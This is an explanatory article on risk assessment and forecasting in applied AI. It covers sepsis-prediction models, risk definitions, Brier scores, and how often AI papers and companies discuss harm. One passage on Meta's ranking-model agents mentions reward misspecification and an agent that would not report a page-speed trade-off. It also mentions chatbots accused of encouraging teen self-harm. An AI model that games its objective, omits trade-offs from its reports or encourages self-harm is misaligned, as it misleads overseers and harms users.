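# Risk assessment and forecasting in applied AI research

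## What it means to assess a technology's risks and to forecast its effects

Risk assessment is a systematic way of identifying what could go wrong with a product or activity, estimating how likely each failure is and how bad it would be, and judging whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Its quantitative methods developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Technology forecasting is a looser family of methods for estimating what a technology will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it and what effects that will have.

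Applied AI research, whether in a university or a company, builds or tests AI systems for particular uses, such as medicine, education, recommendation or coding. Its basic product is a measurement of how well a system does its task. Risk assessment and forecasting both use that measurement, but it cannot replace either of them.

### A model that watches for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is hard for doctors to recognize early, and *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that mortality rises by about 8% for each hour treatment is delayed. Many hospitals therefore run software that checks patient records for signs of sepsis. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic record systems, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The model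 gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

A typical paper on a model like this uses past patients' records to measure how well the scores separate those who developed sepsis from those who did not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies, most of them on past records, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.913, but their range for a comparable model in a new setting was wide, from 0.660 to 0.983.

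A model's measured performance depends on how researchers count its predictions, even for the same group of patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) silently ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they judged each stay once, by its highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as a ward would receive them. For patients with sepsis, the highest score was taken from the eight hours before onset. Judging hour by hour also increased the number of false alerts per true alert from 6 to 24.

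A risk assessment starts with working out whom the model's errors hurt. If the model misses a patient with sepsis, that patient may get antibiotics hours late. If it flags a patient without sepsis, a nurse loses time, the patient may receive unnecessary drugs, and the staff learn to dismiss alerts, which endangers the next patient who is correctly flagged.

The assessor then wants to know how often each error happens. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the same Epic model through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case that began within the next 12 hours. (Turning such rates into a number of injured patients takes a further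 calculation, with one hospital's own figures.)

Finally, an assessor needs to establish what catches an error before it does damage. Wong and colleagues suggest bedside screening by nurses and short team meetings to sort true alerts from false ones. These measures help with false alarms, but a patient who never triggered an alert still depends on a doctor or nurse noticing the problem unprompted. An assessor also cannot assume that staff read the alerts carefully, since the clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

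A forecast would also cover things that no patient record contains. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025, and a forecast would estimate how many will use it, or something that has replaced it, ten years later. It would also estimate whether nurses who trained with the alerts will still recognize sepsis when the system is down, and whether earlier treatment will save hospitals more money than answering the alerts costs them.

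### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, hazardous situations and harms, terms that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The international standard for medical devices, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A sepsis model that gives low scores to some septic patients is a hazard even if no ward uses it. Once nurses rely on its scores, there is a hazardous situation. The harm is organ failure in a patient who was treated late. For AI systems in general, harm also has to include damage to institutions, such as a court that bases rulings on invented precedents.

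The EU's AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), and the medical standard has the same two components. ISO (2025) points out in draft guidance on machine learning in medical devices that the general standards for AI instead define risk as the effect of uncertainties on objectives, which suits the management of an organization. By that definition, a delayed product launch is a risk even if no patient is harmed, so the term "AI risk assessment" can mean different things in different documents.

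The most useful definition for what follows is an older and more exact one. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote with nuclear power much in mind, and reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole list:

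R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

A hazard is a risk with the probabilities left out. The ocean, for example, is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. The liner is a safeguard, and adding safeguards reduces the risk but never to zero.

Filling in even one line of the list can take a lot of work, as a published safety study of another sepsis system shows. The AI Clinician is an experimental program that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) identified four dangerous scenarios for it. In one, a patient with low blood pressure gets no such drug and little or no fluid, leading to organ failure and death. They checked intensive-care records to see how common this was. Blood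 pressure was below their cut-off at 29,089 of 984,269 data points, and at 15,630 of those the human clinicians had treated the patient this way. Some of the clinicians may have had good reasons that the records omit. The counts also measure how often the dangerous decision occurs, not how likely a patient is to die of it.

Many engineers reduce the list to one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* describes the common practice of multiplying the probability of an undesired event by its consequences to get an expected loss, for example in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A 1-in-10 chance that ten patients get treatment late and a 1-in-1,000 chance that a thousand do both give an average of one delayed patient, but a hospital would prepare for the two events quite differently. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole distribution, as a curve that shows the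 probability of at least a given level of damage. An average is convenient for ranking a long list of small risks, but it hides rare disasters, which are often the reason for doing the assessment.

An obvious objection is that nobody can list every scenario, so the dangerous one will be missing. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability too. They argued that the absence of any such event so far is evidence, and that analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how much a given number of years without one should change their estimate. This works better for a reactor type with decades of operation than for a new AI system, which may have only a few months without such an event on record. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that the classical methods as a whole assume engineers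 can specify most failures in advance, which is a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended settings.

They also observe that a risk depends on what the observer knows. Somebody in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, a hospital that has never tested its sepsis model on its own patients may not know of the dangers in using it. They add that a risk can be judged acceptable only by considering its benefits and the alternatives, which carry risks of their own. A hospital that rejects a system like the AI Clinician still has the risks of doctors working without it. In three of the four scenarios, the AI Clinician recommended fewer dangerous decisions than the human clinicians had made, with no significant difference in the fourth.

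### One system, or a whole technology

An assessor of a hospital AI system can specify exactly what to study, such as one version of the model, used at a set threshold on particular wards over the coming year. Each probability of harm in the assessment is a small forecast, but it assumes that most other conditions stay the same. A ten-year forecast of AI in hospitals cannot be limited to one system or assume stable conditions, because the vendor will replace the model, competitors will appear, and rules and staffing will change.

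Adding up many assessments does not produce a forecast. Each of 731 hospitals might correctly find its own risk acceptable, yet a faulty update from their shared vendor could silence the alerts in all of them on the same night. The hospitals would also miss a loss of skill that built up over years and across a profession. Nor can a forecast replace a local assessment. Even if sepsis software were shown to reduce deaths nationwide, a particular hospital would still not know whether to switch it on, because performance varies between sites. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

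### What a system can do, and what it changes

Readers easily confuse two kinds of AI forecast. A capability forecast is about what systems will be able to do, for instance that a sepsis model will reach an AUROC of 0.95 by a certain year. A forecast of social effects is about what will happen to people and institutions, for instance that sepsis deaths will fall by a tenth. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, similarly distinguishes technology indicators, which track how well a technology functions, from social indicators, such as economic or demographic figures.

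The field's main terms also differ in whether they describe capabilities or effects. "Human-level AI" describes a capability, though people disagree about what would count as reaching it. Gruetzemacher defines "transformative AI" by its effects, as any set of AI technologies with the potential to "dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life for social groups". He thinks AI could plausibly have such effects without ever reaching human level. Surveys about when machines will match people may therefore produce different dates from surveys about when machines will transform society.

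A technology's effects depend on other people's decisions as well as its capabilities. A better sepsis model saves lives only if hospitals install it, staff see the alert and believe it, and treatment starts earlier than it would have anyway. Wong and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's model performed better than the first on every measure and at every site, but they did not design their study to detect an effect on deaths, and they leave that question open. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI as well, meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

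### Why "long-range" is relative

Forecasting is difficult when much will change before the forecast date and the pace of change is uncertain, so the number of years ahead is a poor guide to how long-range a forecast is. Suppose hospital spending grows by between 2% and 4% a year. After ten years it will have grown by a factor of between 1.22 and 1.48, and the high estimate will be about a fifth larger than the low one. Now suppose some measure of AI performance doubles either every six months or every twelve, and nobody knows which. After two years it will have grown either sixteenfold or fourfold. The high estimate is four times the low one, so by this standard the two-year AI forecast is longer-range than the ten-year spending forecast.

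A technology can change faster than the institutions that use it. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and its second in 2022, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first in August 2025. Someone who knew little about machine learning could have correctly predicted in 2018 that hospitals would be slow to change their software. A technology's effects are therefore sometimes easier to forecast than its capabilities, because institutions move slowly. They can also be harder to forecast, because they depend on those capabilities and on many other factors.

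### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast such as "AI will transform hospitals" is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong. Researchers can score a forecast that names an event, a date and a probability, such as "a 30% chance that more than 2,000 US hospitals will use an AI sepsis alert on December 31, 2030."

Kaplan and Garrick argue that a one-time event can have a probability, though some people object that nobody can repeat the event and count the results. They define probability as a number that communicates a degree of belief, and distinguish it from frequency, which is the result of repeated trials. Frequency supplies the scale for probability. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower, blindfolded, from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

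Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. One outcome therefore can't establish or refute calibration, and forecasts that take ten years to resolve build up a track record very slowly. In medical software, Tuttle and colleagues note that Epic's score of 0 to 100 is not an absolute probability, though it looks like a percentage. A patient with a score of 40 ranks above one with 20 but does not necessarily have a 40% chance of sepsis. Calibration matters whenever a threshold triggers treatment, yet Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, found that studies of sepsis prediction models report calibration rarely and inconsistently.

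The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 5% to an event that then happened scores (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025, while one who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
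|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of a hundred events. If five of them happen, the average score is 0.0475, where lower is better. If thirty happen, it is 0.2725, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. When a forecaster says *p* and events of that kind happen with frequency *q*, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures poor calibration and is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster can't expect to improve the score by reporting a probability above or below their actual estimate. The second term measures how unpredictable the events are given what the forecaster knows.

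Brier scores depend partly on how easy the questions are, so comparing them can mislead. About 3.3% of the encounters in the study by Wong and colleagues involved sepsis. A model that gave every patient a 3.3% chance would be perfectly calibrated and would get a Brier score of about 0.03, far better than most forecasters manage on political questions, even though it couldn't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. A fair comparison needs forecasters who answered the same questions.

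## How often AI papers discuss the harm their work could do

The people who build an AI system are an obvious source of scenarios for assessing its risks. AI researchers publish largely through conferences, so conference rules strongly influence whether papers discuss harm. Since 2020, several research groups have counted how many papers do, and their results range from about a fifth to nearly all. Much of that variation comes from what each conference required and what each group chose to count.

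### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the leading machine-learning conferences. In 2020 its organizers required every paper to include an impact statement covering both good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and reviewers could not reject a paper because of the statement alone. If their work was very theoretical, authors could write that the question did not apply.

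Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 broader impact statements. They grouped excerpts into themes as they read, without a fixed list of topics, until new statements added little, and then counted how many statements mentioned each theme. Efficiency came up in 30% of statements, bias or fairness in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in only 6%. Some of these themes are barely about society. Authors often presented greater efficiency as good in itself, without saying whom it would help.

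The statements also varied widely in how specific they were. One group worked through what its method could mean for parole decisions, while others only named a field of application. Sixty-four percent of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but some of these only named a domain such as healthcare. Only 31 of the 300 mentioned when effects might occur, and those rarely did more than separate immediate effects from long-term ones. When authors wrote about uncertainty, they mostly meant that an assumption might fail or that an algorithm had no guarantees. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk calls for scenarios, probabilities and consequences, but a typical statement gave only part of a scenario and perhaps a consequence.

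Some authors listed only benefits. A few denied any harm, including one group that wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others said without giving a reason that their work had no foreseeable societal consequence, copying a sentence the organizers had suggested for theoretical work.

The NeurIPS requirement to discuss societal impact probably still drew out material that papers would otherwise have lacked. In 2020, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined the values expressed in influential machine-learning papers. They found accuracy, efficiency and generalization, and they called overt consideration of benefits or harms to society "extremely rare", as Nanayakkara and colleagues recount. Most authors wrote something when NeurIPS asked them directly, though the comparison is rough because influential papers aren't a cross-section of a conference.

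*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected all 1,898 statements. Their average length was 169 words, and the median was 138. The shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

To count opt-outs, they treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found that 185 papers, or 10%, had opted out. The rate was 25% for papers on theory and only 2% for papers on applications. It varied little by employer, at 11% for purely academic papers, 9% for mixed ones and 7% for purely industrial ones, though the industrial group had just eight opt-outs. Applied researchers almost never opted out in 2020, but their statements were often short. Papers on computer vision, the largest applied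 topic, averaged 166 words, compared with 265 for papers on health.

Ashurst and colleagues also tried to compare how much attention authors gave to good and bad effects. They counted synonyms, using a database that groups English words by meaning. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in an average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. For "strength" and "limitation" the averages were 1.3 and 0.6. This is a crude proxy, as they acknowledge, because an author can write that a method could help doctors find tumors, or help a stalker, without using any of the counted words. The emphasis on benefits is more convincing because Nanayakkara and colleagues also noticed it, by reading rather than counting words. Ashurst and colleagues give these averages only for all the papers together, so the figures don't show whether company authors emphasize benefits more than academics do.

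### What happened when the statement became optional

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. From 2021, authors filled in a checklist instead, with one question about whether they had discussed potential negative impacts on society. Any such discussion now counted toward the page limit, although the organizers allowed an extra page. They also gave themselves the power to reject papers on ethical grounds.

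Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact" and found statements in 768 of them (32.9%). The drop from 90% may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the search would miss a discussion that used none of the phrases. They read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers to check and found no missed discussions, but with so small a sample the miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. In that case nearly half of the 2021 papers would have contained a discussion, which would still be a steep fall in one year at one conference.

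They then coded a random 231 of the statements. In 14% the authors wrote about malicious users, such as people who make deepfakes, and in 18% they warned against using the method outside its intended setting. Both hazards start with someone other than the authors. Although the organizers had by then narrowed the request to negative effects, 36% of the statements covered benefits. Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 11% of the statements, and in five (2.2%) they had carried one out. One of these five groups, worried about the environmental impact of training large models, had devised an approximation that needed much less computation.

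The 2021 conference also had ethics reviewers, who read papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. Liu and colleagues analyzed 96 of their reviews, covering 50 papers. About half of the reviews recommended that the authors identify or discuss a problem more fully, and 27% recommended steps to reduce harm. Two-thirds suggested adding material to the paper, while only 6% suggested removing something, such as an experiment in predicting whether a face was attractive. The harshest reviews may be missing from this sample because the conference did not publish the reviews of 215 rejected papers.

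### The checklists of EMNLP 2025

These NeurIPS figures describe the field before ChatGPT. A larger and more recent count covers research on language processing. Authors who submit to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), fill in a checklist on responsible research. The organizers kept the answers private until EMNLP 2025, one of the association's main conferences, when they began publishing them with each accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review announced the change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

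In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) found that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the risks or social impacts of their work, and that 44.9% of the justifications for answering "no" on the checklist were poor. They collected 73,922 answers from the 23-question checklists of 3,214 papers, 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a track for accepted papers with narrower contributions. They used a language model to extract the answers from the published files, then checked 2,911 items by hand and found three errors.

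The 53% figure depends on what "dismissed" means. The question on the form is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", and authors can answer "yes", "no" or "N/A". Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers in the main track, about 12% of the papers. If the 53% includes every answer other than "yes", then roughly 41% of the papers were marked "N/A".

An author who answers "no" admits that the paper lacks a discussion of harm, without denying that there is a risk. "N/A" is harder to interpret. According to the key printed on the published forms, it means that the question does not apply to the work. Presumably some authors choose it because they believe their work is harmless, and others because they just want to finish the form. It also takes the least effort, because authors have to explain a "no" and give a section reference for a "yes", but do not have to add anything to an "N/A".

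Authors can leave the question blank, as Jin, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) did on the form for a paper at EACL, the association's European conference. A blank is a fourth case in the official key, but Jinnath and Zhao sort every answer into "yes", "no" or "N/A", so they must have counted any blanks at EMNLP in one of those three groups.

People can also disagree about how many authors should answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao think all of them should, and the question is compulsory. ACL Rolling Review's looser guidance asks for a discussion of "any potential positive or negative societal impacts", and an author who sees none could fairly take that as permission to write nothing. The best argument for the stricter view is that authors are poor judges of whether their own work is harmless, and nobody else can check their reasoning if they write "N/A" without explanation.

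Some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. The roughly 47% who answered "yes" therefore probably include some whose papers have no real discussion of harm, though Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how often this happened.

Their second headline result is less about risk than it seems, because the 44.9% covers 2,074 "no" answers to all the detailed questions on the form, including those on software licenses and computing budgets. They also judged explanations by length, counting those of ten words or fewer as poor and longer ones as adequate, whatever their content, a weakness they acknowledge. The number of completely empty explanations is more reliable, and it was only 213, or about 10%. The risk question had the highest share of empty explanations, at 17.1% of its "no" answers, but that amounts to about 38 of 1,809 papers.

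They also looked for contradictions, such as an author who answers "no" to whether the work involved human annotators and then "yes" to a question about how those annotators gave consent. The abstract says 6% of checklists contain a contradiction, but the body of the paper reports 281 of 1,809 main-track papers, or 15.5%, and 18.1% in Findings. These figures can't both be right as described, and the one in the body is preferable because it comes with counts that readers can check. Both measure how carefully people fill in forms. None of the contradictions involves the risk question, which doesn't depend on an earlier answer.

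After these corrections, a little under half of main-track authors said they had discussed risks, about one in eight said they had not, and most of the rest said the question did not apply. This is less damning than 53% "dismissing" risks, but still poor for a compulsory question.

### Education and music

A checklist records what authors say about their own papers. In two applied fields, researchers have read the papers themselves.

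In *Incentives Of EdTech*, Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reviewed 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education, such as automatic essay scoring and tutoring systems. Three team members read the papers, spending about 45 minutes on each. They graded how each paper dealt with each risk it raised. The top grade was for reducing the risk directly or discussing it in substantial depth, the middle grade for leaving it to future work, and the lowest for mentioning it briefly.

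Authors raised bias in 46 of the papers, and seven of those (15.2%) earned the top grade for it. Only 12 papers mentioned hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, although a tutor that teaches errors is an obvious hazard. Far more authors discussed the limits of their methods (69 papers) or datasets (60). Few discussed the treatment of people in their own studies, but those who did usually acted on it. Eight of the 11 papers that mentioned informed consent got the top grade, as did all ten that mentioned fair pay. Researchers can settle consent and pay before a study ends, but bias in an essay marker may only show once schools use it.

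These grades involve a good deal of judgment. On a trial batch of 25 papers, the readers agreed only 57% of the time about which risks the authors had raised. Gaudeau and colleagues therefore describe the results as indicative trends, and the count of seven papers could easily have been five or ten.

The findings on deployment are more reliable, because the readers agreed completely about it on the trial batch. Of the 204 papers, 162 presented a system that had never been tried with real users, and only 20 reported actual deployment. An essay marker that nobody uses hasn't harmed anyone, which partly excuses a short discussion of risk. But the papers also rarely described the classrooms where the system might be used or the dangers it would bring there. A school that adopts the system later would have to work these out for itself.

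*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compares a conference where the ethics statement is optional with one where it is compulsory. The statement is optional at ISMIR, the main conference on computer analysis of music, which offers authors a free extra page for ethics. In 2024, 37 of 133 papers included one. Six of these statements said only that an ethics board had approved the study, and two others also had no real content, which left 29 papers (22%) that discussed possible harm. The most common subjects were copyright infringement (13 papers) and the loss of musicians' jobs (8).

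NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement, and 49 of the 50 papers there that mentioned AI or machine learning had one. But the conference asks authors about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and few covered much else.

Barnett and colleagues also selected 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 included an ethics statement. Two of those statements (15%) discussed copyright infringement, compared with 45% of the substantive ISMIR statements. The researchers suggest that companies may be wary of admitting the problem. This is plausible, since six of the 13 took care to say that the training data had been obtained legally, but it remains a guess because the sample is small and the researchers partly chose it themselves.

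### Two answers from 2026

Percentages don't show how much individual answers differ. In Li, Liang and Raj's *MLE Agents* (2026), three engineers at Meta describe how they let AI agents rewrite the model that ranks suggestions on a search platform with over a billion requests a day. The agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325, and the resulting model raised search volume by 0.23% in a live test.

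The paper includes the NeurIPS checklist, on which authors now have to say whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. Li and colleagues answered "No". They explained that they had covered the benefits but had not yet discussed the risks in comparable detail, and they listed five risks that they had left out:

- reward misspecification, in which the agents pursue a measure that differs from what the engineers really want
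- adaptive overfitting, in which repeated trials on the same test data make the model look better than it is
- unsafe changes to the model
- greater use of computing power
- effects that differ between groups of users.

This is a fair start on a list of hazards, though it doesn't give their likelihood or severity. The new model had already made the search page slower to load, and the researchers note that an agent told only to improve quality will not report such a trade-off.

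Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) answered "Yes" to the same question for *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, a study of language models that pass data through the same layers several times. They explain that they believe the effects of this particular work are negligible, but that the wider field has clear potential for harm, which they cover in an appendix.

In a tally of the answers, the second paper would count as discussing harm and the first would not. Yet the first paper's explanation for its "No" contains more about the dangers of a specific system in daily use. These two answers are not representative, but they are a good reason to distrust a tally made without reading the explanations. Tallies from different conferences are also hard to compare because the forms define "N/A" differently. On the NeurIPS form, it means that the work has no impact on society,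 which is a much stronger claim than the ACL's "does not apply".

### What counting text can establish

| Conference | What authors had to do | Papers with some discussion | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Write a statement, or say it did not apply | 90% | Ashurst and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Answer a checklist question; statement optional | 33% | Liu and colleagues |
| ISMIR 2024 | Nothing; free extra page | 22% | Barnett and colleagues |
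| NIME 2024 and 2025 (AI papers) | Write a statement on funding, consent and similar matters | 98%, mostly on those matters | Barnett and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2025, main track | Answer a checklist question | About 47%, by authors' own account | Jinnath and Zhao |

The shares in this table depend more on the conferences' rules than on the year, and the counts cover different things in different fields, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. The best comparison is between the first two rows, which are one year apart at the same conference. It suggests that many authors write about harm only when they must. The NIME row suggests that they also tend to write about whatever the instructions mention. Why they seldom go further on their own is a question of incentives, time and training.

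All of these researchers counted words on a page or answers on a form, so they couldn't measure how much thought went into them. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault gathered some evidence on this by surveying 50 researchers about NeurIPS 2020. Most had spent less than two hours on their impact statement, though some who supported the requirement said that thinking about the question was the most valuable part. An author may write "not applicable" after an hour of thought or after none. A long, fluent paragraph doesn't prove much effort either, particularly now that a language model can produce one in seconds. Companies may also assess risks in internal documents that they never submit to a conference.

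Text counts are even weaker evidence about later harm. None of these groups tracked the systems once they were in use, so their work can't show whether systems with careful impact statements hurt fewer people. Finding out would require matching papers to products and then to incident records, and most of the education papers would have no product to match. For a school or hospital deciding whether to adopt a system, the fact that a paper left out the risks matters more than the reason, because someone else will then have to analyze them.

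## What AI companies study, disclose and are required to assess

AI companies write about risk in conference papers, in research on their own websites, and in annual reports, where they warn investors about AI. Companies that train the most capable models also release safety policies and test results, and some of this has been compulsory since 2025.

### Research on systems after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 (about one in eight) dealt with safety or reliability. The 2026 journal version uses the same papers, so neither version covers the past twenty months.

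To find the safety papers, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" and "evaluation", which eliminated about half of the collection. They then used a language model from OpenAI to decide whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability and to sort those that were into eight categories, including one for risks after a product is deployed. The model was given only titles and abstracts and could choose only one category per paper. As a result, some papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user, were placed under alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend.

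Strauss and colleagues therefore ran a separate keyword search for high-risk subjects across all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. They found that only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) deal with these subjects, compared with 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578). These totals are smaller than the number of papers collected because they credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors. For example, a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

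The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) summarizes its result more boldly, saying that fewer than one in twenty company papers examine what happens after release. A keyword search can't show that, because the 4% it found is only the share of company papers that mention certain sensitive subjects. The medical search looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper on diagnosing patients that used none of those words, and would count one that merely mentioned hospitals as possible customers. Only 26% of the medical papers it found, and 18% of the financial ones, also counted as safety research, so most of them were probably about performance.

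| Subject of the keyword search | Company papers (share of 1,527) | University papers (share of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addictive design | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
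| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, and more on every subject. Adjusted for this, the shares in the table show that companies published proportionally less mainly on medicine, misinformation and, less clearly, finance. They published proportionally twice as much on accuracy, perhaps because customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or writes broken code. Neither group published much on persuasion or sycophancy, and Strauss and colleagues found no papers on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. By then Character.ai, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, was facing lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them.

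A smaller analysis in the same paper used two language models to identify which papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with systems in use, for example through user studies or data from live products. Only 15% to 35% did, split about evenly between companies and universities. This estimate is rough because both models left many papers unclassified, but it suggests that most testing research by either group does not cover systems after release.

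A company can see how people use its product, what goes wrong and which safeguards fail, while researchers at universities mostly depend on press reports of incidents and a few collections of released chat logs. Yet the team found only four papers on content moderation and filtering, which companies run every day. Companies do publish some of what they know. Anthropic, for instance, has described cases in which people used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. But several of these institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, and a count of public papers can't show whether a company has stopped studying a problem or only stopped publishing its results.

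### Responsible AI in papers and patents

The five companies in that study are unusual because they train very large models and have whole teams working on safety. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider group, all 1,771 firms with at least one US patent on AI. The researchers counted papers on responsible AI, which they define as the critical examination of AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. An ordinary paper on making a model more reliable probably wouldn't qualify.

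Of these firms, 519 had published AI research. In the January 2026 revision of the study, 34.5% of the 519 had published at least one paper on responsible AI. In Ahmed's summary of an earlier version (2024), 11.2% of publishing firms were involved in such research. The data end in 2022 in both versions, so the difference must come from how the researchers counted. Even by the higher figure, about 340 of the 519 had published nothing on the ethical, social or legal side of AI.

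Ahmed and colleagues also used patents to examine whether the research reached commercial products. Patents of all kinds cited 88 responsible-AI papers by company authors and 7,532 of their conventional AI papers. An earlier version of their paper reported that patents on AI itself cited three responsible-AI papers and more than 1,400 conventional ones. They conclude that responsible-AI research has had minimal impact on what companies sell.

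The ratio of 86 to 1 partly reflects how few responsible-AI papers companies write. If they wrote 50 conventional papers for each one on responsible AI, and inventors were equally likely to cite a paper of either kind, the ratio of cited papers would already be 50 to 1. Most research also never appears in a patent, whatever its subject. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) found that US patents had cited only 10.1% of nearly 3.4 million articles from 244 prominent journals.

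It is also unclear what a patent citation measures. Bryan and colleagues explain that American patents list references on the front page because everyone involved in an application has a legal duty to disclose earlier work they know of that bears on whether the invention is new and non-obvious. The duty doesn't cover research that helped them avoid an unpromising path, and much of the purpose of research on harm is to help people avoid bad designs.

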